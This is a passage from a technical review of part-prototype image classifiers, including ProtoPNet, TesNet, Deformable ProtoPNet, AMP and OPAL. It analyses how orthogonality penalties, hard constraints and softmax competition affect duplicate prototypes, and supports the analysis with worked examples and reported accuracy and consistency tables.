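where ‖·‖² is the sum of all squared entries. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9, BBᵀ − I has zeros on the diagonal and 0.9 in the other two places, so the loss is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. It is 0 for orthogonal vectors and 2 for identical ones. For n unit vectors, it equals n(n − 1) times the mean squared cosine, so apart from scale it is the pull-away term applied to prototype vectors.

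A second term pushes the classes apart. Ten orthogonal vectors span a ten-dimensional subspace, and BᵀB is the matrix that projects any feature vector onto it. The separation of two classes is

D = ‖B₁ᵀB₁ − B₂ᵀB₂‖ / √2

and training maximises the sum of D over all pairs of classes. If the vectors within each class are orthonormal, then D = √(10 − S), where S is the sum of the 100 squared cosines between the prototypes of one class and those of the other. The term is therefore an orthogonality penalty between classes.

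Without the orthonormality loss, the separation term would reward duplicates. If two classes each had ten copies of a single vector, and the two vectors were orthogonal, D would be 10. With ten orthogonal prototypes per class, D can't exceed √10 ≈ 3.16. But at the published settings, the orthonormality loss is much stronger than the separation term. After weighting, ten copies in each of 200 classes would raise the orthonormality loss by 1.8 and improve the separation term by only about 0.014.

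The ablation starts with a TesNet that has neither the orthonormality loss nor the separation term, then adds them in that order. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after each addition.

| Convolutional network | Birds: orthonormality | Birds: class separation | Cars: orthonormality | Cars: class separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | +0.2 | +1.9 | −0.9 | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | +0.5 | +1.1 | −0.8 | +1.4 |
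| ResNet-34 | +0.4 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| ResNet-152 | −1.3 | +2.4 | −1.0 | +2.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +1.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | +0.4 | +1.6 | +0.2 | +1.4 |

The term that keeps the prototypes of a class apart made little difference to accuracy on average, while the term that keeps the classes apart helped in every case. Averaged over the six networks, the full TesNet was about 4.2 points more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds, and TesNet without either term was already about 2.5 points more accurate.

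There is less evidence on duplicates. In the supplement, Wang and colleagues plot the cosines between prototypes. ProtoPNet's prototypes are correlated, while TesNet's are nearly uncorrelated even without the orthonormality loss, and the loss reduces the correlation further. Part of this difference may come from ProtoPNet's final activation function, a sigmoid, which makes every number in a patch vector positive, so even the vectors for a wing and a foot have a positive cosine. The supplement also compares the two models' explanations for one European goldfinch. ProtoPNet's three strongest prototypes are all wings, while TesNet's are a wing, the head and brown plumage.

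### Deformable ProtoPNet: parts that move to the same place

*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) builds each prototype from several parts arranged in a 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 grid. Each part is a vector that the network compares with one patch. For every image, a small additional network computes how far to shift each part from its place in the grid, so that the prototype can fit a bird with its head turned or wings raised. The prototype's similarity is the sum of the dot products between its parts and the patches at their shifted positions.

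Donnelly and colleagues noticed, without giving a count, that the movable parts of a prototype often duplicated one another when there was no further regularisation. A likely reason is that a rigid grid matches each part to a different patch, whereas movable parts can all shift to the most informative one.

Their remedy is TesNet's formula with more rows. The matrix P contains every part of every prototype of a class, which makes 40 rows for ten 2 × 2 prototypes and 54 rows for six 3 × 3 prototypes. The loss is

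L_ortho = Σ over classes ‖PPᵀ − r²I‖²

Each part has length r = 1/√ρ, where ρ is the number of parts in a prototype, so that a whole prototype has length 1. The diagonal target is therefore r², not 1.

Comparing parts matters because a penalty on whole prototypes can miss duplicates. Let a and b be two orthogonal vectors, and consider prototypes with two parts each:

- Prototype 1 is (a, a) and prototype 2 is (b, b). Their dot product is a·b + a·b = 0, although each consists of two copies.
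- Prototype 1 is (a, b) and prototype 2 is (b, a). Their dot product is again 0, although both contain the same two parts.

Donnelly and colleagues' loss penalises both cases, but the shorter vectors weaken the penalty. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 add 1.62 to the loss. Two parts with the same cosine add 1.62/16 = 0.10 in a 2 × 2 prototype and 1.62/81 = 0.02 in a 3 × 3 prototype. With the same weight on the loss, the penalty for a pair of near-copies is therefore about a fifth as large in the larger prototype.

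The paper reports accuracy with and without the loss for 2 × 2 prototypes on full bird photographs, using ResNet-50. The "angular margin" in the table makes images look more similar to the prototypes of wrong classes during training than they are, so the network has to separate the classes more clearly.

| Setting | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid parts, angular margin | 86.2% | 86.4% |
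| Movable parts, angular margin | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Movable parts, no angular margin | 86.1% | 85.2% |

The loss barely reduced accuracy with the margin but lowered it by 0.9 points without it. The network without a margin may have had less room to keep its classes apart while also spreading out the parts within each class, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't measure duplication, so we don't know whether the loss reduced it as intended.

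### Too few dimensions

At most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the sum of all squared dot products, including each vector with itself, is at least n²/d. If n is larger than d, the penalty ‖PPᵀ − I‖² therefore can't fall below n²/d − n. For example, three unit vectors in a plane have a penalty of at least 9/2 − 3 = 1.5, which they reach when the lines they lie on are 60 degrees apart.

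TesNet has ten prototypes per class in 64 or 128 dimensions, so the prototypes within a class can all be orthogonal to each other. But its 200 bird species have 2,000 prototypes in total, and at most six species could have mutually orthogonal subspaces in 64 dimensions, or twelve in 128. The separation term therefore can't reach its best value for all pairs of classes at once.

Many more vectors than this limit allows can still be nearly orthogonal. By the same formula, 2,000 unit vectors in 64 dimensions can have a typical cosine of only 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Orthogonality between all classes isn't obviously desirable anyway, since two species can both have a red eye. The limit matters more when one class has many parts. Making all 54 parts of six 3 × 3 prototypes orthogonal would use 54 of the 64 dimensions.

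### Replacement can bring the copies back

The orthogonality penalty applies while the prototypes are free vectors. The network then replaces them with patches from training photographs, and nothing in this step keeps them orthogonal.

In ProtoPNet, two prototypes that are close to each other can have the same nearest patch, in which case they become identical. This probably explains many of the 63 identical pairs counted earlier, since training rarely makes two vectors exactly equal.

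Orthogonal prototypes can still be replaced by the same patch. TesNet's rule, as written in the paper, replaces each prototype with the patch that has the largest dot product with it, which favours long patch vectors. For example, if the prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a class has the patches (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3), each of the first two patches points in the same direction as one prototype and has a dot product of 2 with it. But (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with both prototypes, so it replaces both.

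Deformable ProtoPNet picks patches by angle, which avoids this problem, but its patch vectors have no negative entries. For example, the free vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, but the second has a negative entry, and the closest possible patch vector by angle is (1, 0). If that patch replaces the second vector and the first stays the same, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71 and the penalty for unit vectors rises from 0 to 1. Non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no feature is active in both, which is unlikely for two patches of the same bird. Deformable ProtoPNet also takes all parts of a prototype from one photograph, choosing the best total match, so a single part may move further than it would if the network replaced it separately.

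Training after a replacement could repair some of the damage, but not after the last one, because in both networks only the output weights change from then on. Donnelly and colleagues trained Deformable ProtoPNet for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and replaced the prototypes after the 20th and the 30th. TesNet's supplement doesn't specify whether the plotted cosines come from before or after the last replacement.

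A theorem in the ProtoPNet paper guarantees that the replacement leaves the predicted label unchanged if each prototype moves only a little compared with its distance from the image's patches and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the guarantee requires a gap of at least 13.9 points. The theorem doesn't cover the variety of the prototypes, and the label can stay the same even when several of them land on one patch.

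### Consistency and stability

Most early evidence for part-prototype networks consisted of selected pictures. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two scores that use the 15 body parts marked in the bird photographs.

For each prototype and each test photograph of its class, they enlarge the similarity map to the photograph's size and draw a 72 × 72 pixel box around the map's peak. They then list the marked body parts inside the box.

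- A prototype is consistent if some body part is in the box in at least 80% of the photographs. The consistency score is the share of consistent prototypes.
- The stability score is the share of photographs in which the list stays the same after random noise is added to the pixels, averaged over prototypes.

The table shows consistency in percent. The last column is Huang and colleagues' own revised version of ProtoPNet.

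| Convolutional network | ProtoPNet | Deformable ProtoPNet | TesNet | Revised ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 15.1 | 39.9 | 53.3 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 | 44.2 | 48.6 | 50.7 |
| VGG19 | 31.6 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.9 | 61.4 | 63.1 | 52.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 | 46.7 | 62.2 | 56.3 |

At least two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed to stay on one body part. The networks with orthogonality penalties did much better, though they also differ from ProtoPNet in other ways. The networks differed less in stability, which ranged from 53.8% to 60.4% for ProtoPNet and from 58.2% to 67.5% for TesNet.

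The revised ProtoPNet applies the orthogonality loss to the prototypes of each class. Its consistency was 13 to 38 points higher than the original's, and its accuracy was 2.6 to 5.8 points higher. Stability rose with four of the five convolutional networks and fell by 3.5 points with VGG19. But Huang and colleagues also replaced the distance-based similarity with TesNet's dot product and chose new training settings, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the orthogonality loss.

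Neither score measures duplication. Ten copies of a prototype that always activates on the bird's head would get 100% for consistency, and also for stability if noise didn't change where they activated.

Huang and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's last training stage gives some prototypes a negative weight for their own class. Duplicates are one possible cause, since the split of weight between copies is arbitrary. With a further change, the revised network computes each class score only from that class's prototypes, using positive weights that sum to 1. In a separate ablation, this change raised consistency by another 6 to 15 points.

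Huang and colleagues explain the gain using two sparrow species with almost identical wings. A wing prototype for the chipping sparrow has to match that bird's wing but not the field sparrow's, which makes it unreliable. When the other classes no longer count, the prototype can match both. With ResNet-34, the average number of similar prototypes in other classes rose from 3.9 to 8.5 per prototype. TesNet gained accuracy by pushing the classes apart, while this network gained accuracy and consistency by letting them resemble each other. Similar prototypes in different classes may therefore be harmless or even useful, unlike copies within a class.

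### Where these networks stand now

TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet were among the most accurate part-prototype networks of 2021, but newer designs have overtaken TesNet. In Jia and colleagues' comparison on birds with ResNet-50, accuracy was 84.0% for ProtoPNet, 86.2% for TesNet, 86.6% for the best earlier competitor, and 88.4% for their own network, AMP, which forces prototypes to stay exactly orthogonal. Consistency was 56.0% for ProtoPNet, 61.5% for TesNet, and 76.8% for AMP. TesNet's stability, at 41.8%, was no better than ProtoPNet's 42.0%. The comparison leaves out Deformable ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's consistency is far higher here than in Huang and colleagues' tests, so such scores are comparable only within one study.

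The newest networks also rely less on penalties. *OPAL* (Carretero, 2026) replaces the separation, clustering and diversity losses with a fixed orthonormal space and competition between prototypes for image regions. It reports leading accuracy among interpretable networks on most of five datasets.

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks and still list redundant prototypes among the open problems. They attribute many of them to giving every class a fixed number of prototypes. Later networks share prototypes between classes, prune them or penalise their number, but none of these methods determines how many prototypes a task needs. The review also found that researchers don't agree on how to evaluate the explanations, and that the networks are not yet competitive with ordinary classifiers in accuracy.

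## AMP: prototypes that are forced to stay orthogonal

TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet only penalise duplicate prototypes, whereas AMP (Adaptive Manifold Prototypes) prevents them. Its hard orthogonality constraint makes the prototypes of a class exactly perpendicular again after every training step. Jia and colleagues, who developed AMP, consider this necessary because they trace duplicates to a pull that they believe overpowers any penalty late in training.

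### Neural collapse as a cause of duplicates

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling after the network labels every training image correctly. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct class's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.007 for a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps, which is easier when the last layer receives similar inputs for all images of a class.

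Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured this effect in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* and named it neural collapse. They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets, well past the point where training error reached zero. The last-layer vectors of each class moved towards their mean, and the class means spread out until they were all about equally far apart.

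Jia and colleagues apply this to patches. They argue that late in training, every patch vector of a class approaches the class mean. The class's prototypes then match the patches best by moving to the mean too, so all ten become copies of one another. A soft penalty may keep the prototypes apart early on, but the classification loss eventually outweighs it.

The step from images to patches is the weak point. Papyan and colleagues measured one vector per image. In a ResNet, this vector is the average of the patch vectors, so it can be the same for every image even when the patches within each image differ. Suppose every grebe photograph has two patches, a neck with vector (2, 0) and a bill with vector (0, 2). The average is always (1, 1), so there is no variation between images, yet the neck and bill vectors are orthogonal. *Feature Collapse* (2023) describes a separate effect in which patches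 that play the same role in the task, such as two patches of grass, get the same vector. This would give all necks the same vector, but necks and bills would share one only if they played the same role, which is conceivable because both indicate a grebe.

Even for whole images, the collapse is usually incomplete in practice. One reason, given by Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, is that deep layers can't arbitrarily change the features they receive. In *Neural Collapse by Design*, Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart images of the same class remain after ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The distance was 1.05, where full collapse would give 0, and a loss designed to produce the collapse reduced it to 0.05.

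The variation that remains can also be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five and trained a network on those. Its image vectors appeared to collapse into five clusters, but each cluster still consisted of two groups that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 epochs. A simple classifier trained with only these groups as labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes.

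Jia and colleagues don't measure the spread of the patch vectors or the similarity of the prototypes, so neural collapse is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of duplicates. Duplicates may also arise without it, since ProtoPNet's fixed output weights already reward copies in the first stage of training.

### Another suspect: one loss for features and prototypes

*Why Prototypes Collapse* (Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues, 2025) studied duplicate prototypes in self-supervised networks, which train without class labels. Such a network compares two altered versions of a photograph with thousands of prototypes, and training rewards it when both versions match the same ones. The prototypes serve as cluster centres, not explanations. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) had reported that many of them become redundant.

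Arteaga and colleagues count prototypes as distinct if the angle between them is at least about 13 degrees. The table includes two ways of preventing duplicates, a penalty and decoupling.

| Self-supervised method | Prototypes | Distinct after training |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 (1.5%) |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 (10.8%) |
| iBOT-vMF | 8,192 | 1,804 (22.0%) |
| iBOT-vMF with a penalty on close prototypes | 8,192 | 7,895 (96.4%) |
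| CAPI, partly decoupled | 16,384 | 16,383 (over 99.9%) |
| CARP, fully decoupled | 65,536 | 65,536 (100%) |

The team blames duplicate prototypes on training the prototypes jointly with the encoder, which turns photographs into vectors. Training adjusts both to lower the same loss, and moving prototypes together can lower it without improving the encoder. For example, merging two prototypes removes one way in which the model could assign the two versions of a photograph differently.

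Decoupling gives the prototypes an objective of their own. A clustering rule first moves each prototype to a weighted average of the image vectors:

cₖ = Σᵢ γᵢₖhᵢ / Σᵢ γᵢₖ

Here hᵢ is the vector of image i, and γᵢₖ is the share of that image assigned to prototype k. The encoder then trains against these prototypes without changing them. Arteaga and colleagues prove that two prototypes with different shares almost never coincide. The proof doesn't cover prototypes that are already identical, because two identical clusters get the same shares and therefore the same average. In practice, all of decoupled CARP's prototypes stayed distinct, even when the required angle was 60 degrees.

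Jia and colleagues describe a process that begins once the training errors vanish. That can't explain the collapse in self-supervised methods without protection against duplicates, where two thirds of the prototypes had collapsed after ten epochs. But these networks aren't part-prototype networks, and neither team tracked how ProtoPNet's prototypes change during training. Joint optimisation can't be the only cause of duplicates in explanations, because they also appeared in the plain network that Qi and colleagues fitted to a frozen classifier. Decoupling also changes the objective the prototypes are trained on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a loss.

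More distinct prototypes didn't always improve accuracy. On iNaturalist, a dataset of 8,142 species with very uneven numbers of photographs, decoupling raised CARP's accuracy from 45.9% to 48.9% but lowered DINO's from 45.3% to 36.2%. Arteaga and colleagues attribute DINO's drop to its sensitivity to training settings. On ImageNet, decoupling at first cut DINO's accuracy from 68.9% to 27.8%, but extensive retuning brought it back to 68.7%.

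### How AMP keeps the prototypes perpendicular

AMP trains its features and prototypes jointly but limits where the prototypes can go. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the ten prototypes of one class, which Jia and colleagues call basis directions. The constraint is

UᵀU = I

so every column has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others. The set of all matrices with this property is the Stiefel manifold. Training stays on it by repeating four steps:

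1. Compute G, the gradient of the loss with respect to U.
2. Remove the part of G that would change the lengths of the columns or the angles between them. What remains is V = G − U(UᵀG + GᵀU)/2.
3. Move to Y = U − ηV, where η is the learning rate. The manifold is curved and the step is straight, so the columns of Y are no longer exactly orthonormal.
4. Split Y into a product QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R is upper triangular. Q becomes the new U.

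The QR step goes through the prototypes in order and subtracts from each one its component along the earlier ones. Suppose a very large gradient step left two prototypes at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 · (1, 0) from the second gives (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1). The two are then orthogonal again, no matter how strongly the gradient pushed them together.

For a photograph with patch vectors f, the score of the class is

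z = Σₖ σₖ · max over patches of (uₖ·f)²

where uₖ is the k-th prototype and σₖ is its capacity, a learned weight that can't be negative. Capacities let a class use fewer than ten prototypes. This matters because a surplus prototype can no longer copy a useful one and may pick up noise instead. After each gradient step, soft-thresholding subtracts a small amount ηλ from every capacity and sets any negative result to zero. Ordinary gradient descent would leave small positive remainders.

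Most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes and most car photographs with four. Soft-thresholding alone can't explain this at the published settings. If the capacities share the network's learning rate, its subtractions total only about 0.001 over the 100 epochs of training on birds. Unless the capacities start out tiny, most of the pruning must come from the classification gradient.

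AMP doesn't replace its prototypes with patches from training photographs, a step that can reintroduce duplicates in ProtoPNet. To illustrate a prototype, it shows the training patch with the largest (uₖ·f)². Like TesNet's rule, this favours patches with long vectors, so the user can still see the same patch for two orthogonal prototypes.

### A rotated basis can score the same

Orthogonality doesn't determine which directions the prototypes take. Add up the squared responses of all prototypes to a patch f, with equal capacities:

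‖Uᵀf‖² = fᵀUUᵀf

If Q is any rotation of the ten prototypes within the space they span, UQ gives the same sum, because (UQ)(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. The rotated prototypes are just as orthogonal, but each may be a mixture of several of the original ones.

For example, suppose a photograph has a wing patch (1, 0) and a head patch (0, 1). The aligned prototypes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so one responds to wings and the other to heads. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both respond equally to wings and heads, because squaring removes the minus sign. Each is now a merged concept, and the two have duplicate heatmaps.

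Jia and colleagues add two locality constraints to favour the aligned version. Both take the heatmap (uₖ·f)² and apply a softmax over the patches. The spatial-entropy loss is the average entropy of the resulting maps. The overlap loss is the average cosine between the maps of two active prototypes.

| | Aligned prototypes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Summed response to the wing patch | 1 | 1 |
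| Summed response to the head patch | 1 | 1 |
| Spatial entropy (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Overlap (lower is better) | 0.65 | 1 |
| Score with a separate maximum for each prototype | 2 | 1 |

The last row shows that AMP's actual score can also differ between the two versions. AMP takes the maximum separately for each prototype, so a prototype that fully matches one part scores higher than one that half-matches two. Unequal capacities also break the symmetry, though only partially, as Jia and colleagues note. The rotation problem is therefore milder in AMP than the formula for a single patch suggests.

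Both spatial losses depend on the scale of the features, much like the Hannover group's first diversity score. If a prototype's responses on two patches are 1 and 0, the softmax gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. Doubling the features raises the first response to 4 and changes the shares to 0.98 and 0.02. The entropy falls even though the prototype still responds to the same patch.

### Results on birds and cars

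Jia and colleagues tested AMP on cropped photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent with ResNet-50. For birds, the network was pretrained on iNaturalist. PMG is a classifier designed to distinguish similar classes, but it doesn't explain its labels.

| | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 88.0 |
| TesNet | 86.2 | 89.6 |
| AMP | 88.4 | 92.0 |
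| PMG | 89.2 | 93.6 |

AMP therefore gained accuracy over an ordinary classifier and came within 0.8 points of PMG on birds. To see where the gain came from, the team removed one component at a time:

| Version of AMP | Accuracy, birds | Consistency, birds | Accuracy, cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.4 | 76.8 | 92.0 |
| Without the orthogonality constraint | 85.2 | 65.0 | 90.2 |
| Without capacities | 87.9 | 75.8 | 91.8 |
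| Without the spatial-entropy loss | 87.0 | 73.2 | 91.1 |
| Without the overlap loss | 88.1 | 74.6 | 91.6 |

The orthogonality constraint made the largest difference, followed by the spatial-entropy loss. The overlap loss, which targets duplicates in the image most directly, changed accuracy on birds by only 0.3 points, about as much as the complete version's accuracy varies between runs.

None of these numbers measures duplication directly. The closest evidence is a study by Jia and colleagues, in which 50 participants judged explanations from AMP, ProtoPNet and TesNet. They rated how distinct the highlighted regions were, whether the evidence was enough to recognise the object, and whether the explanation left out noise. AMP did significantly better than the other two, but it typically uses only three or four prototypes, which leaves fewer chances for duplicates. The study didn't include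 AMP without the orthogonality constraint, so the ratings don't show how much of the advantage came from it.

### Does the classification loss overpower a soft penalty?

The ablation compares a hard constraint with no constraint. It doesn't test a well-tuned penalty in place of the constraint, so it can't show that the classification loss would overpower one. TesNet has such a penalty and is 2.2 points less accurate than AMP on birds, but it also lacks AMP's capacities and spatial losses.

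Removing the constraint may also let prototype lengths vary, in addition to permitting copies, because the condition UᵀU = I fixes both lengths and angles. If lengths do vary in the unconstrained version, a prototype can double in length and quadruple its response while its capacity stays the same. The sparsity penalty on capacities then becomes much less effective. A cleaner test would keep every prototype at length 1 and vary only the weight of the orthogonality penalty.

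Evidence from other networks suggests that penalties often do keep prototypes orthogonal. Jia and colleagues cite *ProtoVAE* (2022) in support of their claim, but that network uses a soft penalty to keep the prototypes of a class from collapsing to its centre. According to *Pantypes* (2024), which builds on ProtoVAE, training typically satisfies this penalty early, and increasing its weight barely changes how diverse the prototypes are. ProtoVAE's shortcoming seems to be that orthogonal prototypes can still lack variety, which a hard constraint wouldn't fix.

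In the self-supervised networks, the penalty that kept 96.4% of the prototypes distinct is

−(1/K) · Σₖ log dₖ

where K is the number of prototypes and dₖ is the distance from prototype k to its nearest neighbour. Its push grows as 1/dₖ, so two prototypes at a distance of 0.01 repel each other ten times as strongly as two at 0.1. A squared-cosine penalty does the opposite, with a push about ten times *weaker* at the smaller distance. Whether the classification loss can overpower a penalty may thus depend on its formula as much as on its being soft.

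This penalty has its own drawbacks. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* found that features learned with it transferred less well to other datasets. In Arteaga and colleagues' tests on iNaturalist, the penalty raised DINO's accuracy by 3.7 points but lowered CARP's by 0.6, probably because its weight had been chosen for DINO. A hard constraint has no such weight to tune.

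### If all patches became identical

Suppose the diagnosis behind AMP is right and training makes every patch vector of a class equal to the same vector μ. The response of prototype k is then (uₖ·μ)² at every patch, so its heatmap is flat, and after the softmax all the heatmaps are identical. Keeping the prototypes orthogonal doesn't prevent this. With μ = (3, 4) and the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1), the responses are 9 and 16 everywhere. The user would see two orthogonal prototypes with different contributions, but neither would point to any part of the bird.

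The capacities would also allow a form of single-signal collapse. If the prototypes rotate to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the responses become 25 and 0, so the first prototype gives a score of 25 with a capacity of 1. To reach the same score, the original pair needs a capacity of 1 on each prototype, or 1.56 on the second alone. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a single active prototype that points at the class mean. The other prototypes would remain orthogonal, with capacities of zero.

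The spatial losses couldn't reverse this, because flat, identical maps have the highest possible entropy and overlap, where the gradient of both losses is zero. They can only help earlier, while the patches still differ.

The consistency scores indicate that training doesn't make all patches of a class identical. If it did, the peak of a heatmap would be arbitrary, and hardly any prototype would stay on one body part. But more than half of the prototypes did, both in ProtoPNet and in AMP without the constraint. A partial collapse is still possible, since small remaining differences between patches could be enough to keep the peaks in place.

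Prototypes can also share a location even when the features haven't collapsed. Carretero tested how often orthogonal prototypes do this, using a score that is 0 if all prototypes of a class peak at different places and 100 if they all peak at the same one. On birds, the score was 77.3 with orthogonal axes alone and 1.7 when the prototypes also competed for image regions.

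## OPAL: fixed orthogonal axes and competition for image regions

AMP learns ten directions for each class and keeps them perpendicular. In OPAL (Orthonormal Prototype Alignment Learning), Carretero and colleagues instead fix each prototype in advance as one axis of a coordinate system, so the prototypes are orthogonal before training starts and can't move. They also drop the auxiliary losses of earlier prototype networks and train OPAL in a single stage with an ordinary classification loss.

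### From a photograph to a distance

Let C be the number of classes and m the number of prototypes per class. In the main experiments m is 5, which makes 1,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. OPAL classifies in five steps:

1. As in ProtoPNet, a convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid of patch vectors. A learned projection converts each vector into C·m numbers, one for each prototype. These are the channels.
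2. At each patch, a softmax across all C·m channels turns the numbers into shares. A channel can gain share at a patch only if other channels lose it there.
3. For each channel, OPAL keeps only the largest share over all patches.
4. It scales the resulting list of C·m numbers to length 1. Call this list z.
5. It compares z with an anchor for each class, which has 1/√m in the m places of that class and 0 everywhere else. The smaller the distance, the higher the class score.

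Since z and the anchor both have length 1, their squared distance is 2 − 2·cos(z, anchor), so the class with the nearest anchor is also the one with the highest cosine.

In OPAL, "prototype" means little more than "channel". Carretero and colleagues require non-negative prototypes because z has no negative entries, and they prove that a full set of non-negative orthonormal vectors can only be the coordinate axes in some order. But the neurons of any explanation layer lie on orthogonal axes in this sense, even if they all have the same activation. What a channel responds to depends on its weights in the projection, and no term in OPAL's loss prevents two channels from having similar weights.

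### Why the anchor favours several active prototypes

With m = 3, the anchor has three equal entries. The table assumes that all channels of other classes are at zero.

| Activations within the class | Cosine with the anchor | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| One active channel: (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Two equal channels: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Three equal channels: (1, 1, 1)/√3 | 1 | 0 |

A class therefore gets its best score when all its prototypes are equally active. Carretero and colleagues prove this for any m when the combined length of the class's entries in z is fixed.

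However, the easiest way to make channels equal is to make them copies. If three channels have the same projection weights, their activations match on every photograph. An ordinary explanation layer doesn't penalize copies, but here they also bring z closer to the anchor. Only the softmax step might discourage duplicates.

### Orthogonal axes without competition

Carretero and colleagues tested this by removing the softmax and keeping the projection, the maximum over patches and the orthogonal axes. To measure duplicates, they find the patch where each of the class's m prototypes peaks. If the peaks fall on D different patches, the Spatial Prototype Collapse score for that photograph is

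SPC = 1 − (D − 1)/(m − 1)

They average the score over the test photographs and report it as a percentage. With five prototypes, the score is 0% for five different patches, 75% for two and 100% for one.

The table compares the two versions with the plain image network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. The last column gives the accuracy of complete OPAL with one prototype per class, so a class can't contain duplicates.

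| | Plain network: accuracy | No softmax: accuracy | No softmax: SPC | OPAL: accuracy | OPAL: SPC | OPAL, m = 1: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.2 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 85.6 | 1.7 | 81.3 |
| Cars | 87.8 | 85.5 | 78.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 84.9 |
| Cats and dogs (Pets) | 91.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.8 | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Dog breeds | 85.3 | 87.2 | 93.6 | 86.9 | 4.9 | 86.1 |
| Flowers | 95.6 | 94.0 | 72.1 | 96.1 | 0.1 | 93.3 |

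Orthogonal axes alone do not remove the duplicates. On birds, the five prototypes peaked on an average of 1.9 different patches without the softmax and 4.9 with it.

Competition raised accuracy by 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points on birds, cars and flowers, but lowered it slightly on the other two datasets, where duplication was worst. Without the softmax, five prototypes were about as accurate as one, with a difference of at most 1.1 points on any dataset (last column). The drop may have occurred because one prototype was already enough for cats and dogs, so copies did not harm classification. Four of the five reasons there were usually repeats, but this could not be detected from accuracy.

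Carretero and colleagues credit both the axes and the softmax with preventing collapse. Their evidence for the axes is a gain in accuracy, which averaged 4.1 points when they added the anchors to otherwise matching versions. They publish the collapse score for only two versions, both with the anchors, so it's unclear whether the anchors reduce duplication at all. Testing a network with the projection, softmax and maximum but an ordinary classifier on top would settle this, but they publish neither a collapse score nor an accuracy result for one.

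Across nine image networks and five datasets, OPAL matched or beat the plain network's accuracy in 39 of 45 cases, with an average gain of 2.9 points. Some of this gain may come from the training schedule. With ResNet-50 on birds, OPAL reached 80.8% and the plain network 72.6%, but Jia and colleagues got 85.1% from a plain ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist. On ImageNet, OPAL was 0.6 points less accurate than plain ConvNeXt-Tiny.

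### One patch can still serve three prototypes

The softmax appears to stop several prototypes from using the same patch, since their shares there can't exceed 1 in total. But they can divide the patch between them. Take 200 classes with m = 3, hence 600 channels. Suppose the three grebe channels each have a share of 1/3 at the neck, and at every other patch all 600 channels have 1/600. After the maximum, z has three entries proportional to 1/3 and 597 proportional to 1/600. Its cosine with the grebe anchor is

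(1/√3) / √(3/9 + 597/600²) ≈ 0.9975

If each grebe channel had its own patch with a share of 1, the cosine would be 0.9997. The softmax cuts the copies' activations to a third, but scaling z to length 1 then reverses nearly all of that reduction.

This is consistent with the formal analysis, which covers how activation is divided among channels but not where they peak. In the proof, "collapse" means that only one channel of the class is active, whereas in the collapse score it means that all channels peak on one patch. Three channels that share the neck equally still reach the maximum combined length that the proof allows.

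Competition matters more when other classes' channels are active. Suppose a patch of water gives a share of 0.3 to a channel for another species. The cosine with the grebe anchor is then 0.985 if the three grebe channels have separate patches, but 0.886 if they share one. Channels that share a patch have smaller shares, so the other species' channel lowers the cosine more. This is probably why training usually separates the peaks even though the formula permits copies.

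Prototypes still occasionally share a patch. One shared patch among five prototypes adds 25 to a photograph's collapse score, so an average of 4.9 on the dog photographs means that up to a fifth of them have at least one shared patch. For birds, the proportion is at most 7%.

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) used this kind of competition before OPAL. Their prototype network, *PIP-Net*, combines a softmax across prototypes at each patch with a maximum over patches. They train it to assign the same prototype to two altered versions of a patch. A single prototype active on every patch of every photograph would satisfy this perfectly, so they needed another loss that rewards each prototype for appearing at least once per batch. OPAL has no such matching task, and its anchors already require every prototype of a class to be active.

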